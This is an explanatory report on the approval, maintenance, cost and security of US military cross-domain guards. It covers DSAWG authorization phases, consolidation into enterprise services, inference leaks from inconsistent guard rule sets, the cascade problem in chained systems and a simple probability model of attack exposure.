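Three organizations supply the ratings for that assessment. The support element usually rates the sensitivity of the data and most of the risk of attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency rates the type of partner at the other end of the connection, and DISA rates the threat from the guard's position on the wider network. The technical board votes on whether it agrees with the combined rating, and can change the rating or recommend further protections.

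The DSAWG then decides whether the owner may test the guard at its site. Approval normally gives the owner two weeks of testing, which must fall within a 90-day window. An owner who cannot get the equipment and people ready in time can ask for more time.

The choice of product affects how many times the owner must return to the boards. If the Defense Department has never fielded the technology, or the board wants extra protections first, the owner must bring the test results back for another decision. For a previously fielded product that needs no extra protections, the DSAWG can approve operation in advance, provided the support element is satisfied with the test results.

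A new product also needs laboratory testing before it reaches the site. An existing product needs it too if it requires a new filter or a significant change to its security configuration, but the laboratory then tests only the controls that the change affects. The Department of Defense requires the National Security Agency to conduct or oversee penetration tests of new products and new versions, in which testers try to defeat the security features. Developers must deal with every high-risk finding before site testing begins.

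Laboratory assessment can be slow. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announces that a newer guard from the ISSE program office has reached the baseline list after months of assessment. An owner who chooses a product already on the list avoids that wait, but may still face it if the data requires a new filter.

### Phase 3: site assessment and authorization

Site testing checks whether the guard is configured correctly and whether the surrounding network supplies the protections the guard depends on. In some cases, a "red team" also simulates an attack. Under the department's policy on sharing evidence, a second owner does not have to repeat earlier tests of the same product, but still has to test whatever depends on the new site.

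The owner must give DISA at least two weeks' notice of the test dates. DISA also needs the test plan, the signature of the official who accepts the local risk, proof that the network has a current approval to connect, and a network diagram showing the guard and its ticket number. If the guard connects to SIPRNet, updating the network's record takes two emails to another DISA office, one to have the record unlocked and one to have it locked again.

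After the test, the support element compares the results with the draft risk assessment. If they match and the DSAWG has already approved operation on that condition, DISA can issue the authorization letter. If they differ, the offices that supplied the ratings revise them as necessary, and the case goes back to the boards with another 14 days' notice.

After a favorable vote, the owner must still wait for DISA's letter before operating the guard. The letter expires no later than the network's approval to connect or the local official's authorization, whichever ends first. DISA will not issue a letter that would expire within two weeks of the request. The owner of a guard that has passed every test could therefore still have to wait for someone to renew the network's paperwork.

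For urgent, mission-critical needs, the Department of Defense allows an interim authorization within 24 to 48 hours, but the owner must then take the guard through a full risk decision. For ordinary cases, the total duration cannot be calculated from the notice periods and monthly meetings, because engineering and testing can take any amount of time. The schedule is therefore not enough to determine whether the process is faster than the one-to-two-year wait Bailey described in 2008.

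### Phase 4: operation and review

The boards can approve a guard for up to three years of operation, but DISA issues each letter for no more than one year and replaces it after an annual review. A guard with minimal impact on shared networks usually skips the second and third phases, and its letter can last three years.

For the annual review, the owner checks the guard's configuration, confirms that people are using it as approved, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a report. The support element then judges whether the risk has changed. The case has to go back to the technical board and the DSAWG only if the three-year approval has expired, and they then consider whether to extend it.

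The Department of Defense also requires an on-site inspection at least once every three years, in which inspectors check the owner's assessment. Between inspections, the review relies heavily on what the owner reports. An official who finds a guard operating without approval, or outside its approved configuration, must tell the chain of command immediately so it can decide whether to disconnect the guard.

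### One approval for many copies

Repeatable authorization removes some of this work for an owner who needs many copies of the same installation, because one set of documents can support several copies without a new case for each. The Department of Defense gives mobile platforms and training systems as examples of such installations.

The copies must serve one specific mission and have the same hardware, software and configuration. They must carry the same data types and flows through the same filters, connect networks at the same classification levels, and operate in matching risk environments. The owner must prove they are identical, using evidence such as site assessments, master configuration disks and cloned drives.

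The original application must include a "proliferation control plan", and the DSAWG sets a maximum number of copies. An owner who wants more must submit a new justification. The owner also reports on the copies every month, or when something changes, and the authorization needs revalidation every year.

A program that fits the same guard into 50 vehicles can meet these conditions much more easily than 50 headquarters can, even if the headquarters all buy the same product. In ISSE, for example, the host unit sets the filtering criteria, and each data flow can have its own security policy, according to Gwin and Barrett. Once two headquarters need different rules, their guards no longer qualify as identical copies. The remedy therefore helps least with the locally configured guards that made up much of the original problem.

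### Patches and other changes

Bailey reported in 2008 that organizations were not adequately maintaining their cross-domain devices, which needed security patches and regular updates to the software that detects malicious code. She said customers wanted to share information without being responsible for deploying and maintaining the equipment. She gave no inspection results and was arguing for enterprise services that her office promoted, but she was in a good position to hear about neglected equipment.

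Her complaint is also plausible because maintaining a guard takes more than installing an update. A patch to a guard may change what it lets through, so officials want to examine it first. Under the current rules of DISA and the Department of Defense, the amount of review depends on the change:

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Patch that the technical board accepts as minor | An updated record and notice to the DSAWG's secretariat |
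| Larger patch, software upgrade, or added channel or network | A new ticket, which normally starts at Phase 2 |
| New filter | Laboratory assessment of the affected controls |
| Replacement with a different technology | A new request, starting at Phase 1 |
| Putting a spare guard into service | Notice to the support element and the secretariat, and a new request |

An owner who is short of staff has a reason to delay a patch that would need a new ticket, which may leave the guard running with a known weakness. To avoid a lapse in service, the DSAWG can allow 30 days of immediate operation after site testing, before the support element has reviewed the results. It usually does this for upgrades and configuration changes to working systems.

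Separate ownership multiplies the paperwork for a single change. If forty commands run differently configured copies of one guard, a major software upgrade can generate forty tickets. Each command also needs someone who understands its configuration well enough to test the upgrade.

The annual review should identify badly neglected guards. Its suggested checks include the current patch level and the dates when the hardware warranty and operating system support end. Bailey's account predates these safeguards, so it may no longer be accurate. No inspection figures were found showing whether maintenance has improved.

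### Administrators and rule changes

The product's developer does some of the upkeep. According to Gwin and Barrett, the ISSE program office surveys a customer's site, installs the system, trains its administrators and runs a 24-hour help desk. Customers pay an annual support fee, which also covers one site visit a year, but Gwin and Barrett do not report the amount.

The local organization still has to run the guard. When an ISSE filter catches a file, the system moves it from the transfer queue to a reviewer's inbox, and someone has to read it and decide what to do. The organization also has to keep the filters in line with its own security policy and help users whose files do not get through.

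According to Koelsch, organizations usually keep contract staff on hand for specialized maintenance and rule-set changes. This is expensive for a guard with little traffic, because the organization needs the expertise even in months when nothing changes. Organizations that share a guard can also share its administrators. Gwin and Barrett expect the host of a shared system to employ one or more full-time administrators and recover the cost through user fees.

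Newer products may reduce the programming that rule changes require. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) advertises a filter in X-ARBITOR that can handle a new data format once an administrator supplies a schema, a formal description of the format's structure. The developer does not have to change the guard's code. This would save money on engineering, but the new schema could still need a laboratory assessment. Department policy requires one for a new filter, and it is unclear whether officials would treat a new schema as a new filter.

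### Obsolete hardware and forced replacement

Gwin and Barrett describe hardware obsolescence as a constant problem for the ISSE guard's program office. A major version takes several years to develop, test and certify, and its operating system runs only on certain hardware. By the time customers receive it, the manufacturer may be close to ending support for that hardware, even if the guard still works well. A minor version can reach customers within months if the office assigns enough people to it.

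ISSE ran on Solaris, an Oracle operating system. Gwin and Barrett praise Solaris's security but report some concern that its user base was shrinking and that support might not last. An outside study examined whether ISSE should move to another operating system. Moving would have taken substantial money and staff while other development and maintenance continued, and hardware would have gone out of date under any operating system. The program office decided to stay with Solaris and test new versions as they were released.

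In 2016, the office was also trying to run ISSE inside a virtual machine on SecureView, the Air Force access solution. SecureView uses x86 hardware, the type found in ordinary PCs, which the office expected manufacturers to support for the foreseeable future. The combined system would also use less equipment and power. Gwin and Barrett wrote before the work was complete, so they do not report whether it succeeded.

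Five years later, the Air Force Research Laboratory described X-ARBITOR as a successor to ISSE Guard. Its backward-compatible interface lets an organization's existing applications connect to the new guard, which should make replacement cheaper. However, the organization still has to obtain the guard, configure it for local data, and take it through the approval phases.

Officials can force a replacement by putting a product on the sunset list, the government's list of CDSs that owners must stop using. The Department of Defense gives four grounds for listing a product: its components are no longer supported, a newer version has replaced it, it no longer meets a need, or it has serious security problems. Owners may therefore have to replace a guard with no known flaw.

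To keep using a listed product past its sunset date, the owner must submit a letter of exception and a plan for moving to a baseline product. Both are due at least a year before that date, or as soon as the need for an exception becomes clear. This gives organizations time to budget, but every organization with its own copy must request its own exception.

Removing the old guard also takes work. It has handled sensitive information and is subject to export controls, so the owner has to follow special disposal rules. DISA marks a guard as operational until the support element confirms it is out of use.

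### The evidence on dollars

Koelsch calls cross-domain solutions (CDSs) some of the most expensive computing systems on the market. He puts the cost of buying and fielding an enterprise-level CDS at "hundreds of thousands of dollars." He expects CDSs distributed among new or existing systems to cost even more but gives no amount.

The range, which dates from 2013, is too broad to use as a unit price. It could mean $200,000 or $900,000, and he does not specify whether it includes site testing, training or the approving offices' labour. It also covers only the start of a guard's service life. His claim that distributed solutions cost more would support consolidation, but he offers no comparison to back it up.

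A search for inspector general audits of CDS costs found none, but it did not cover Government Accountability Office reports or budget documents.

The closest audit the search found concerns a different military consolidation, the Joint Regional Security Stacks. These regional sets of equipment provide firewalls, intrusion detection and other network protection, replacing separate equipment at each base. Nextgov's *Audit Raises Concerns for Pentagon’s Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019) reported that the program had cut more than 2,700 network access points across the Army, Navy and Air Force to 131, but was not meeting other intended outcomes.

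The auditors blamed tools that did not meet users' needs and a lack of operator training before deployment. The program's estimated cost was over $520 million. Defense officials had treated the program as a technology refresh, and therefore as exempt from the department's usual acquisition rules.

This audit gives no price for a CDS. It does suggest that anyone claiming savings from merging guards should count the cost of building and staffing the shared service and check whether users get what they need from it. A lower number of connections is poor evidence on either point.

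### From 18 systems to three

Gwin and Barrett give the most detailed account of what an organization gained by merging its guards. The organization, which they do not name, replaced 18 point-to-point ISSE systems at seven sites with three enterprise systems at three sites.

They report savings in engineering support, licensing, power and administration, and a 50 percent reduction in hardware. Important data also became more available, and the new systems added security and connected to more domains. The three systems transferred more than a billion files a year, an average of about 32 a second.

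The number of systems fell by 83 percent, but the amount of hardware fell by only half, so the average new system had about three times as much hardware as the average old one. An estimate of the savings based only on the number of systems would be too high.

The organization also upgraded its ISSE software during the move. Gwin and Barrett attribute the faster transfers to both the upgrade and the consolidation, so some of the improvement might have come from upgrading the 18 original systems. They do not report the earlier number of files, the cost of the move, or any savings in dollars.

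The article appears to be the program's own account. It directs readers to the ISSE program office, carries an Air Force release number and explains the office's decisions as an insider would. The program had a reason to present its enterprise version favorably, but the kinds of savings it lists are believable because each corresponds to work that an owner must do for every installation.

The current rules make it possible to estimate part of the administrative saving. Suppose that all 18 systems needed ordinary annual reviews, that none had repeatable authorization, and that every approval lasted the full three years:

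| Recurring work | 18 separate systems | Three shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reviews | 18 a year | 3 a year |
| Reviews that include renewal by the boards | 6 a year on average | 1 a year on average |
| Tickets for one major software upgrade | 18 | 3 |

The renewal figures are minimums, because the boards can approve a system for less than three years. Inspectors would also visit three sites instead of seven. The estimate counts events, not hours. Reviewing a large shared system probably takes longer than reviewing a small guard with one flow, so the saving in labour would be smaller than the table suggests.

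### The work that remains after a merger

Organizations still have separate requirements after their guards are merged. One that wants to use an enterprise service goes through much the same Phase 1 with DISA as one that wants its own guard. It still has to explain what data it needs to move, and it must sign a service agreement with the provider.

The amount of further review depends on how closely the new traffic resembles what the system already carries. The Department of Defense requires no further approval for a new customer if neither the system's authorization nor its configuration has to change. In June 2019, the risk committee approved a shorter procedure for adding customers to enterprise systems.

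A new flow qualifies for the shorter procedure only if it uses the same guard between the same two networks as the flow the boards first approved. It must also carry the same types of data through the same version of the filter, with the same logging and no greater risk. The first customer with a particular need therefore bears most of the cost of review, and later customers with the same need can join for less.

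A customer with a new kind of data saves less, because the boards must consider the change to the shared system. Providers make such changes regularly, and DISA notes that the revision part of an enterprise system's ticket number often changes because the provider has added channels. A provider with three systems and many unusual customers could spend more time on changes than on annual reviews.

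As Mohseni describes it, DISA's Citadel environment fits these rules well. Its customers all move software between unclassified and classified development areas, so they are more likely than commands that only share a data center to need the same networks, data types and filters.

Sharing also changes who pays. An organization that gives up its guard no longer needs its own administrators, but it may pay fees to the provider. It could save money even if the department as a whole spends the same amount. Gwin and Barrett report savings for the organization that made the move but give no department-wide figures.

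They also acknowledge that a failure in a shared system affects every organization that uses it. They call this the main disadvantage of the enterprise approach, but a minor concern overall. For a command that cannot operate without its data, an interruption could cost more than maintaining its own guard for several years.

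## What happens when separate guards apply different rules?

Two guards that are each authorized and working as configured can together release information that neither owner meant to release. If both guards connect the same two networks, a reader can combine what each one lets through. If they form a chain, an attacker who defeats them in turn can move data across more classification levels than officials trusted either guard to separate. Computer scientists have proved several results about chains, but the public evidence of inconsistent rules in real guards comes mostly from officials' statements.

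### What a rule set contains

According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021), the security policies behind rule sets generally serve objectives like keeping out malware and limiting the loss of important data. Owners with different missions need different checks to meet those objectives.

Suppose that one command sends fuel requests from SIPRNet to contractors on NIPRNet, and another sends mail-sorting lists to postal staff there. Their rule sets might look like this:

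| Check | Fuel guard | Mail guard |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted format | Fixed-format delivery request | List of units with their locations |
| Field values | Exact position, plus a plausible quantity of fuel | Position given only as a 10 km square |
| Forbidden words | All unit names | Names of current operations |
| Release marking | Releasable to fuel contractors | Releasable to postal staff |
| Human review | None if the request passes every check | A reviewer reads each list |

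A fuel driver needs a battalion's exact location but not its name, while postal staff need its name but only a rough location. Each guard's rules suit its purpose, so an official considering either guard alone would have good reason to accept them.

Rule sets can also diverge after approval. When a new operation begins, one guard's owner may add the operation's name to the list of forbidden words immediately, while another may take a month. Human reviewers add more variation because two people can disagree about whether the same paragraph is safe to release.

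### Rules written for one program's messages

Some rule sets fit one program so closely that no other program could use them. *Synchronization of Unique Identifiers Across Security Domains* (Mittrick and Moss, 2009) describes how the Army Research Laboratory set up a Radiant Mercury guard to carry requests for identifiers. The Defense Department wanted every item in its records of how its forces are organized to have an identifier that was unique across all networks.

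Each identifier has 64 bits. A single server on NIPRNet issues the first 32, known as a seed, to avoid duplicates, and the user's own system generates the rest. When someone on SIPRNet needs a seed, the server there sends a request down through the guard and receives the seed in the reply. Database updates also travel up through the guard so that SIPRNet users can trace who holds each seed.

The request going down needs to contain only the SIPRNet server's account number. The guard blocks and logs any packet that differs from the expected format. It would reject an unclassified fuel request because the format is wrong, and the fuel guard in the example above would reject a request for a seed.

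The laboratory's software used web service calls, in which one program asks another to do something over a web connection. The Radiant Mercury guard had no built-in support for reading the HTTP packets that carry these calls. It also lacked a standard parser for XML, the text format inside them, which made it hard to check messages against a published schema. Technicians instead programmed the guard's own parser to recognize the calls. The team had also shortlisted ISSE Guard and a Naval Research Laboratory device. Either would have needed its own version of the rules, which might have treated an unusual message differently.

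Mittrick and Moss write that the team's computer scientists knew little about security assurance and struggled to explain to the people judging the risk how their software represented data. The misunderstandings led to several rewrites and severe setbacks in the DSAWG's review. The laboratory installed the guard in May 2006 but did not have signed guidance from the data owner until June 2008. The guard was still awaiting vulnerability tests in February 2009, so the case shows how a program ends up with its own rules but not how well those rules worked in operation.

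Even this narrow rule set lets some information out. Each request shows the server on NIPRNet that someone on SIPRNet has asked for a seed, and when. That is probably harmless by itself, but a release can become harmful when combined with other information that reaches the same reader.

### Two guards between the same networks

The fuel and mail guards show how this can go wrong. Suppose three battalions are in the area and both guards report on all of them at 6 a.m. and noon. Positions are in kilometers east and north of a reference point.

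| Time | Fuel guard releases | Mail guard releases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | Deliveries to (34.2, 61.7), (48.9, 12.3) and (41.5, 18.8) | 1st Battalion: 30–40 east, 60–70 north. 2nd and 3rd Battalions: 40–50 east, 10–20 north |
| Noon | Deliveries to (34.2, 61.7), (48.9, 12.3) and (52.0, 18.1) | 1st and 2nd Battalions: unchanged. 3rd Battalion: 50–60 east, 10–20 north |

At 6 a.m., only one delivery point lies in the 1st Battalion's square. A reader with both lists can therefore locate that battalion to within about 100 meters. The 2nd and 3rd Battalions share a square with two delivery points, so the reader can't yet tell which battalion is at which point.

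By noon the 3rd Battalion has moved into a new square, which contains only the point (52.0, 18.1), so it must be there and the 2nd Battalion must be at (48.9, 12.3). That second point was also on the morning list, so the 2nd Battalion was probably there all along, and the 3rd Battalion was probably at (41.5, 18.8) before it moved. The reader now knows the exact position of every named battalion and the route of one.

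Neither guard malfunctioned. The fuel guard never released a unit name and the mail guard never released an exact position, so each owner could test its own guard thoroughly and find no fault. The reader's conclusions depend on both lists covering the same units at about the same times. If the 1st Battalion had needed no fuel and a different unit in its square had ordered some, the reader would have matched that unit's position to the 1st Battalion.

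Two owners could prevent this by agreeing on one rule for the underlying facts, such as never releasing both names and exact positions to the same network, or by making sure that nobody receives both lists. Either remedy requires someone to know about both guards. Approval boards see requests from many owners and might notice the overlap, but each owner's paperwork describes only that owner's installation.

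Moving both flows to an enterprise service would not by itself solve the problem. ISSE, for example, allows a separate security policy for each flow, so one shared guard could release the same two lists. But the same administrators would handle both rule sets, so they would be more likely to notice the conflict.

Different rules also matter for data moving up to a classified network. If one guard removes macros from documents and another lets them through, an attacker who can reach both will use the more permissive one. The stricter guard then does little to keep macros off the network that both guards feed.

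### Guards in a chain: the cascade problem

The laboratory's identifier project also planned a chain of crossings. A server on a Top Secret network would request a seed from the Secret server, which would pass the request to the unclassified server. Security specialists had known since the 1980s that a chain like this can be less secure than the separate approvals of its crossings suggest.

The National Computer Security Center, a US government body, published the first account of this "cascading problem" in its *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987). The document deals with multilevel computers, but its argument also applies to guards, because they too must keep classification levels apart. Its example uses the levels Top Secret, Secret and Confidential, from highest to lowest.

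System A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. Officials have judged each system strong enough to keep its own two levels apart. They then connect the systems so that Secret data can pass between them.

An attacker can get Top Secret data to a user with only a Confidential clearance. The attacker first defeats System A's protections and relabels the data as Secret. The network then carries the data as ordinary Secret traffic to System B, where the attacker defeats the protections and relabels it as Confidential. This leak crosses two levels, but officials accepted only the risk of a one-level leak in each system.

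Checking each connection separately would not reveal the problem. Under the rule for connecting systems, a system could send data only to a neighbor approved to handle data at that level or higher. Systems A and B both handle Secret data, so their link complies. To find the cascade, someone has to know what data every system on the network may handle.

Under the 1987 criterion, a network has a cascading problem if an attacker can use its connections to move data across a wider range of classification levels than officials approved for any single system the attacker has to defeat. The network avoids this problem only if every path from highly classified data to a user without the necessary clearance requires the attacker to defeat at least one system strong enough for the entire drop in classification.

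At the time, the government graded systems from D, the weakest, to A1. A system graded B3 was strong enough to separate Top Secret from Confidential. Upgrading either System A or System B to B3 would remove the cascade, because the attacker has to defeat both. Removing the link would also work, if the organizations could do without it.

*Trusted Network Interpretation* also offers a quick test called the nesting condition. For every pair of systems, the ranges of levels they handle must either have no level in common or fit one inside the other. Systems A and B fail because they share Secret but neither range contains the other. A network can fail this test and still be safe, for instance if Systems A and B are not connected. *The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991) shows that the test can also miss a real cascade when data belongs to separate categories that don't rank above or below one another,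 as compartmented intelligence can.

### How strong is a chain?

Millen expresses the criterion in numbers. In one of his examples, the risk of a drop from Top Secret to Secret is 2, from Secret to Confidential is 1, and from Top Secret to Confidential is 3. He measures each system's resistance to attack on the same scale and takes the strongest system that an attacker must defeat as the strength of the whole path. A path is unsafe when

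max(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ) < R,

where each r is the resistance of a system in which the data moves down a level, and R is the risk of the whole drop. If System A has a resistance of 2 and System B has a resistance of 1, the path has a resistance of 2. The whole drop requires 3, so there is a cascade.

This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because defeating two systems may be harder than defeating the stronger one. The security researcher T. M. P. Lee argued that two systems graded B2 could together resist attack about as well as one graded B3, or better, if their flaws were independent. Millen and the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline* (1990) both discuss his argument.

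Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of two systems. If the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 percent. If both systems have the same flaw, the chance is still 10 percent. Lee acknowledged that independence is hard to demonstrate, and systems with the same operating system may well share flaws. The UCDMO's short baseline list makes shared flaws more likely in a chain of guards, because two owners are more likely to choose the same product.

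A strong system does not help if it is in the wrong place. Suppose officials put a B3 system between Systems A and B, where it exchanges Secret data with both. An attacker can relabel the data as Secret in System A, pass it through the B3 system without changing its label, and relabel it as Confidential in System B, without having to defeat the B3 system, the strongest of the three.

Millen uses a case like this to show that officials cannot safely treat an approved network as a single system. System A and the B3 system form a network without a cascade. If officials record that network as safe from Top Secret down to Confidential and later connect System B, they will miss the new path. They can safely treat a network as one system if every component that separates levels is strong enough for the network's entire range. Otherwise, they have to reanalyze the individual systems whenever they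 add a connection.

Some argued that cascades were nothing special, since staff could already carry a tape from one unconnected system to another. Millen replied that if staff did so routinely, that could be a reason to consider the cascade risk between those systems too. The same reasoning would apply to the CDs that military staff carry between networks.

Radiant Mercury might pass the cascade test. According to Mittrick and Moss, it was certified for connections at "secret and below" and at "top secret and below". If the "top secret and below" certification meant that the guard was strong enough to connect a top secret network directly to an unclassified one, a chain of these guards would meet the 1987 criterion.

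But that criterion measures resistance to attack and does not cover the content of the rules. The owner of a guard between SIPRNet and NIPRNet may assume that SIPRNet holds nothing above Secret and so leave Top Secret code words off the list of forbidden words. If a guard higher up releases one of those words by mistake, the lower guard has no rule to stop it. Two strong guards can then pass the word to NIPRNet without any attack.

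### Finding unsafe connections and removing them

In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian study a more general form of the problem, in which organizations with their own access rules allow some access to each other's files. They define the result as secure if everything an organization allowed internally is still possible and everything it prohibited internally is still impossible, even by an indirect route.

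In one example, a research organization lets Alice read Bob's files but doesn't let Bob read hers. A corporation buys the organization and lets its vice president, Charles, read Alice's files. Charles's secretary, Diana, can already read his files. If the corporation then lets Bob read Diana's files, Bob can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles. Each new permission may look reasonable, but together they break the research organization's rule that Bob may not read Alice's files.

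A computer can find such violations fairly easily by working out every indirect route and checking whether any allows something an organization prohibited. The number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of users. Cascades are also easy to detect. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of computers and links, if the numbers of data classes and user classes stay the same.

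Finding the best repair is much harder. Gong and Qian prove that removing as few of the new permissions as possible is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows. They also prove that, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of permissions of the best one. In a later version, *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (1996), they report that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, which means that no method can answer every case.

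A safe repair is easy to find if it does not have to be the best one. An administrator can start with no new permissions and add them one at a time, leaving out any that would cause a violation. The result is secure, but keeping one permission may force the administrator to reject two others that would have been more useful. People may also disagree about what "best" means. Gong and Qian give an example in which one repair keeps the most direct permissions and another gives users access to the most files overall.

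Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan (2005), in *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem*, describe the same contrast for cascades, which are easy to detect but NP-complete to remove optimally. They report that once their method has listed all the cascading paths, it can quickly break them by cutting a minimal number of links. The main difficulty is then listing the paths, because a network with many connections can have a very large number of them. Cutting the fewest links may also not be the least disruptive option, since one link could carry traffic that is essential to a command.

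The layout of the connections can make it easier to check whether the whole network is secure. Gong and Qian prove that if every system connects only to a central one, the network is secure exactly when each connection is secure. The same holds for any branching layout without a loop. In a ring, however, every connection can pass its own check while the ring as a whole allows prohibited access.

Enterprise services may therefore have a security advantage over point solutions, because separately planned guards are more likely to create loops, while officials could plan a central service to avoid them. But placing many guards in one data center does not by itself remove a loop between the networks they connect. Officials would also still have to examine parallel guards together, because the theorem treats all the permissions between two systems as a single connection.

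The theorems depend on simplified models. Gong and Qian assume that permissions do not change and that anyone who can read a file can pass its contents on. In their model, a person either has access to a file or does not, so it does not cover someone who works out a battalion's position from two partial lists. The cascade results require a complete map of the systems and links, a rating of each system's strength, and a scale for comparing that strength with the risk.

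NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases as networks grow, so the Pentagon may still be able to repair a particular network. Gong and Qian found a fast method for one simple case, in which every system ranks its levels in a single order and the new permissions contain no loops. They consider ordered levels the most common arrangement in military multilevel databases.

A map of the connected networks may be harder to obtain than the computing power to check them. Gong and Qian cite a 1993 DISA estimate that the Defense Department had more than 10,000 networks. Fifteen years later, the UCDMO was still compiling an inventory of the intelligence agencies' cross-domain systems. Without that information, officials could not have run even the easy checks across all the connected networks.

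### Evidence of inconsistent rules in practice

In 2008 Bailey complained about inconsistent security practices but gave no examples of two guards with conflicting rules. Her office was preparing profiles to set minimum security controls for access, transfer and multilevel solutions, which suggests that the defense and intelligence communities had not yet agreed on a minimum.

Mittrick and Moss provide some support from outside that office, describing gaps in the approval process and repeated misunderstandings between developers and reviewers. Such misunderstandings could lead officials to approve rules that don't match what the data owner intended. However, the delays in this case occurred because reviewers kept sending the documents back, which could equally mean they were catching mistakes.

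A limited search found no public audit or test report that compares the rule sets of guards in use, and no documented leak caused by a cascade or by combining the outputs of two guards. Auditors could test for differences by sending the same sample files through every guard between two networks and recording which guards let each file pass. The results would show an attacker which guard to use, so officials would have good reason not to publish them. The lack of public findings is therefore only weak evidence that conflicts between guards' rules are rare.

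## Do more crossings make the networks easier to attack?

More crossings probably make the networks easier to attack if the crossings are similar, because an attacker who wants to enter a classified network needs only one to fail. But the number of crossings is a poor measure of the danger, because one guard that releases documents can be more dangerous than hundreds of one-way devices. Replacing many guards with a shared service should make a breach less likely but can make it more damaging. A limited search found no public data on how often guards fail, so both sides of the debate rely mainly on reasoning and on failures in other kinds of equipment.

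### What one more crossing offers an attacker

Bailey, who complained about connections justified by mission need alone, also wrote that every CDS puts the networks at risk. Even a carefully run guard does so, because each installation brings software that may contain flaws, a configuration that someone may get wrong, and administrators whose credentials an attacker may steal.

Guard administrators' credentials may be the easiest target. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sends red teams to attack military networks during exercises. *Cybersecurity*, DOT&E's report on fiscal year 2018, analyzes four years of these exercises. The red teams preferred stolen credentials to software flaws, partly because defenders are less likely to notice someone who logs in normally. The analysis covers military networks in general, so it does not show how well guard administrators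 protect their accounts. Still, forty commands with their own guards need many more administrator accounts than one provider does.

Adam calls CDSs a "high value target" and lists malicious users and administrators, supply-chain tampering and physical access to the facility among the threats. The White House fact sheet *President Biden Signs National Security Memorandum to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2022) warns that adversaries can try to use CDSs to reach classified networks, but it does not cite an attack in which anyone did so.

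A successful attack can also spread beyond the organization that owns the crossing. In one assessment in DOT&E's 2018 report, a red team gained access to one command's network, and a second team playing the same adversary used that access to attack another command. DOT&E blamed the trust relationships between the two commands. It advised the military to remove connections that critical missions did not need.

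### A simple model

Suppose that each crossing has a probability p of containing at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit in a given year. The chance that a crossing has no such flaw is 1 − p. If there are n crossings and their flaws are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one exploitable crossing is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of a flaw in each crossing | 50 crossings | 800 crossings |
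|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% |

These numbers are purely illustrative. The search found no published estimate of p for guards, and 800 simply stands for a large fleet.

The model helps explain how a large risk can build up through reasonable decisions. At p = 0.1 percent, adding a 51st crossing raises the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An official could easily decide that a mission justifies such a small increase. If officials make the same decision 800 times, the chance of at least one exploitable crossing exceeds 50 percent.

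### Why the crossings are not alike

In practice, p varies between crossings. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reports that in fiscal year 2023, groups of local defenders with more resources and better training tended to be more capable. Poor maintenance would widen the differences between guards.

A one-way diode that only sends data up to SIPRNet cannot leak SIPRNet's data to the lower network. It can still carry a malicious file upward, but the attacker gets no reply through the diode and will find it harder to control whatever the file installs. *Software Vulnerability Report*, a page by the security company NCC Group, explains that software often runs alongside the diode to handle the communication protocols. That software can have flaws of its own.

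Suppose a fleet has 700 one-way taps, each with a 0.001 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, and 100 two-way guards, each with a 0.5 percent chance. The chance of at least one exploitable crossing is 39.8 percent. Removing all 700 taps lowers it only to 39.4 percent, while removing ten guards lowers it to 36.8 percent. An official who wanted to report a large reduction in the number of crossings would remove the taps, even though removing guards would improve security more.

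The count also has to include data that people carry by hand. One reason Adam gives for installing a CDS is that it reduces spills, malware infections and data theft through removable media. If a command removes its guard and its staff go back to carrying disks, the official number of crossings falls by one, but the danger may rise.

Attackers have other ways in. DOT&E considers a persistent adversary highly likely to get through any defensive perimeter eventually. In the 2023 assessments, perimeter defenses worked at most of the commands and services, but red teams that got inside generally succeeded. Removing guards will help less if an attacker can reach the same data through a stolen account or a contractor's network.

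### One shared service instead of forty guards

The case against consolidation is that a shared service concentrates traffic, so one failure affects more users. Gwin and Barrett call this a minor concern, but they are discussing outages and do not consider what a security flaw in a shared guard would expose.

By their own figures, the organization that merged 18 ISSE systems into three handles a billion files a year. If the three systems share that load equally, a one-hour failure in one would hold up about 38,000 files.

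Commands that share a guard all lose service at once, but not necessarily more often. If every guard is down 1 percent of the time, a command loses service 1 percent of the time whether it has its own guard or shares one with five others. But when the shared guard is down, none of the six commands can pass urgent data for the others. A provider can reduce this risk with a spare system, which a single command may not be able to afford.

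Moving flows to a shared guard can make a breach less likely but more extensive. Suppose forty commands each run one flow through their own guard, and each guard has a 0.1 percent chance of a breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 3.9 percent. If all forty flows move to one guard with the same 0.1 percent chance, a breach becomes about 39 times less likely but exposes forty flows instead of one. In both cases, an average of 0.04 flows are exposed each year.

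Whether the shared guard is safer then depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to read or alter data in transit gains much more by compromising the shared guard than by compromising one of the forty separate guards. Someone who wants to enter SIPRNet can do similar damage through any of the forty, because they all lead to the same network. Consolidation therefore helps much more against attempts to enter SIPRNet.

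A shared guard will probably be harder to secure than a single point solution because it has more users and filters and will attract more determined attackers. But in this example, it would make an intrusion into SIPRNet more likely only if it were more than about 39 times as likely to be breached as one of the old guards.

Poor management could use up some of that margin. The Pentagon's Advana platform collects data from 437 systems, and an audit reported by MeriTalk found that its managers had not put several required controls on the connections. Advana is a data repository, not a CDS, but it shows that managers can neglect the connections to a central system too. Operators of the Joint Regional Security Stacks, which are shared network defenses, also lacked training. Defense officials told auditors that the audit findings relied on outdated information, according to Federal News Network.

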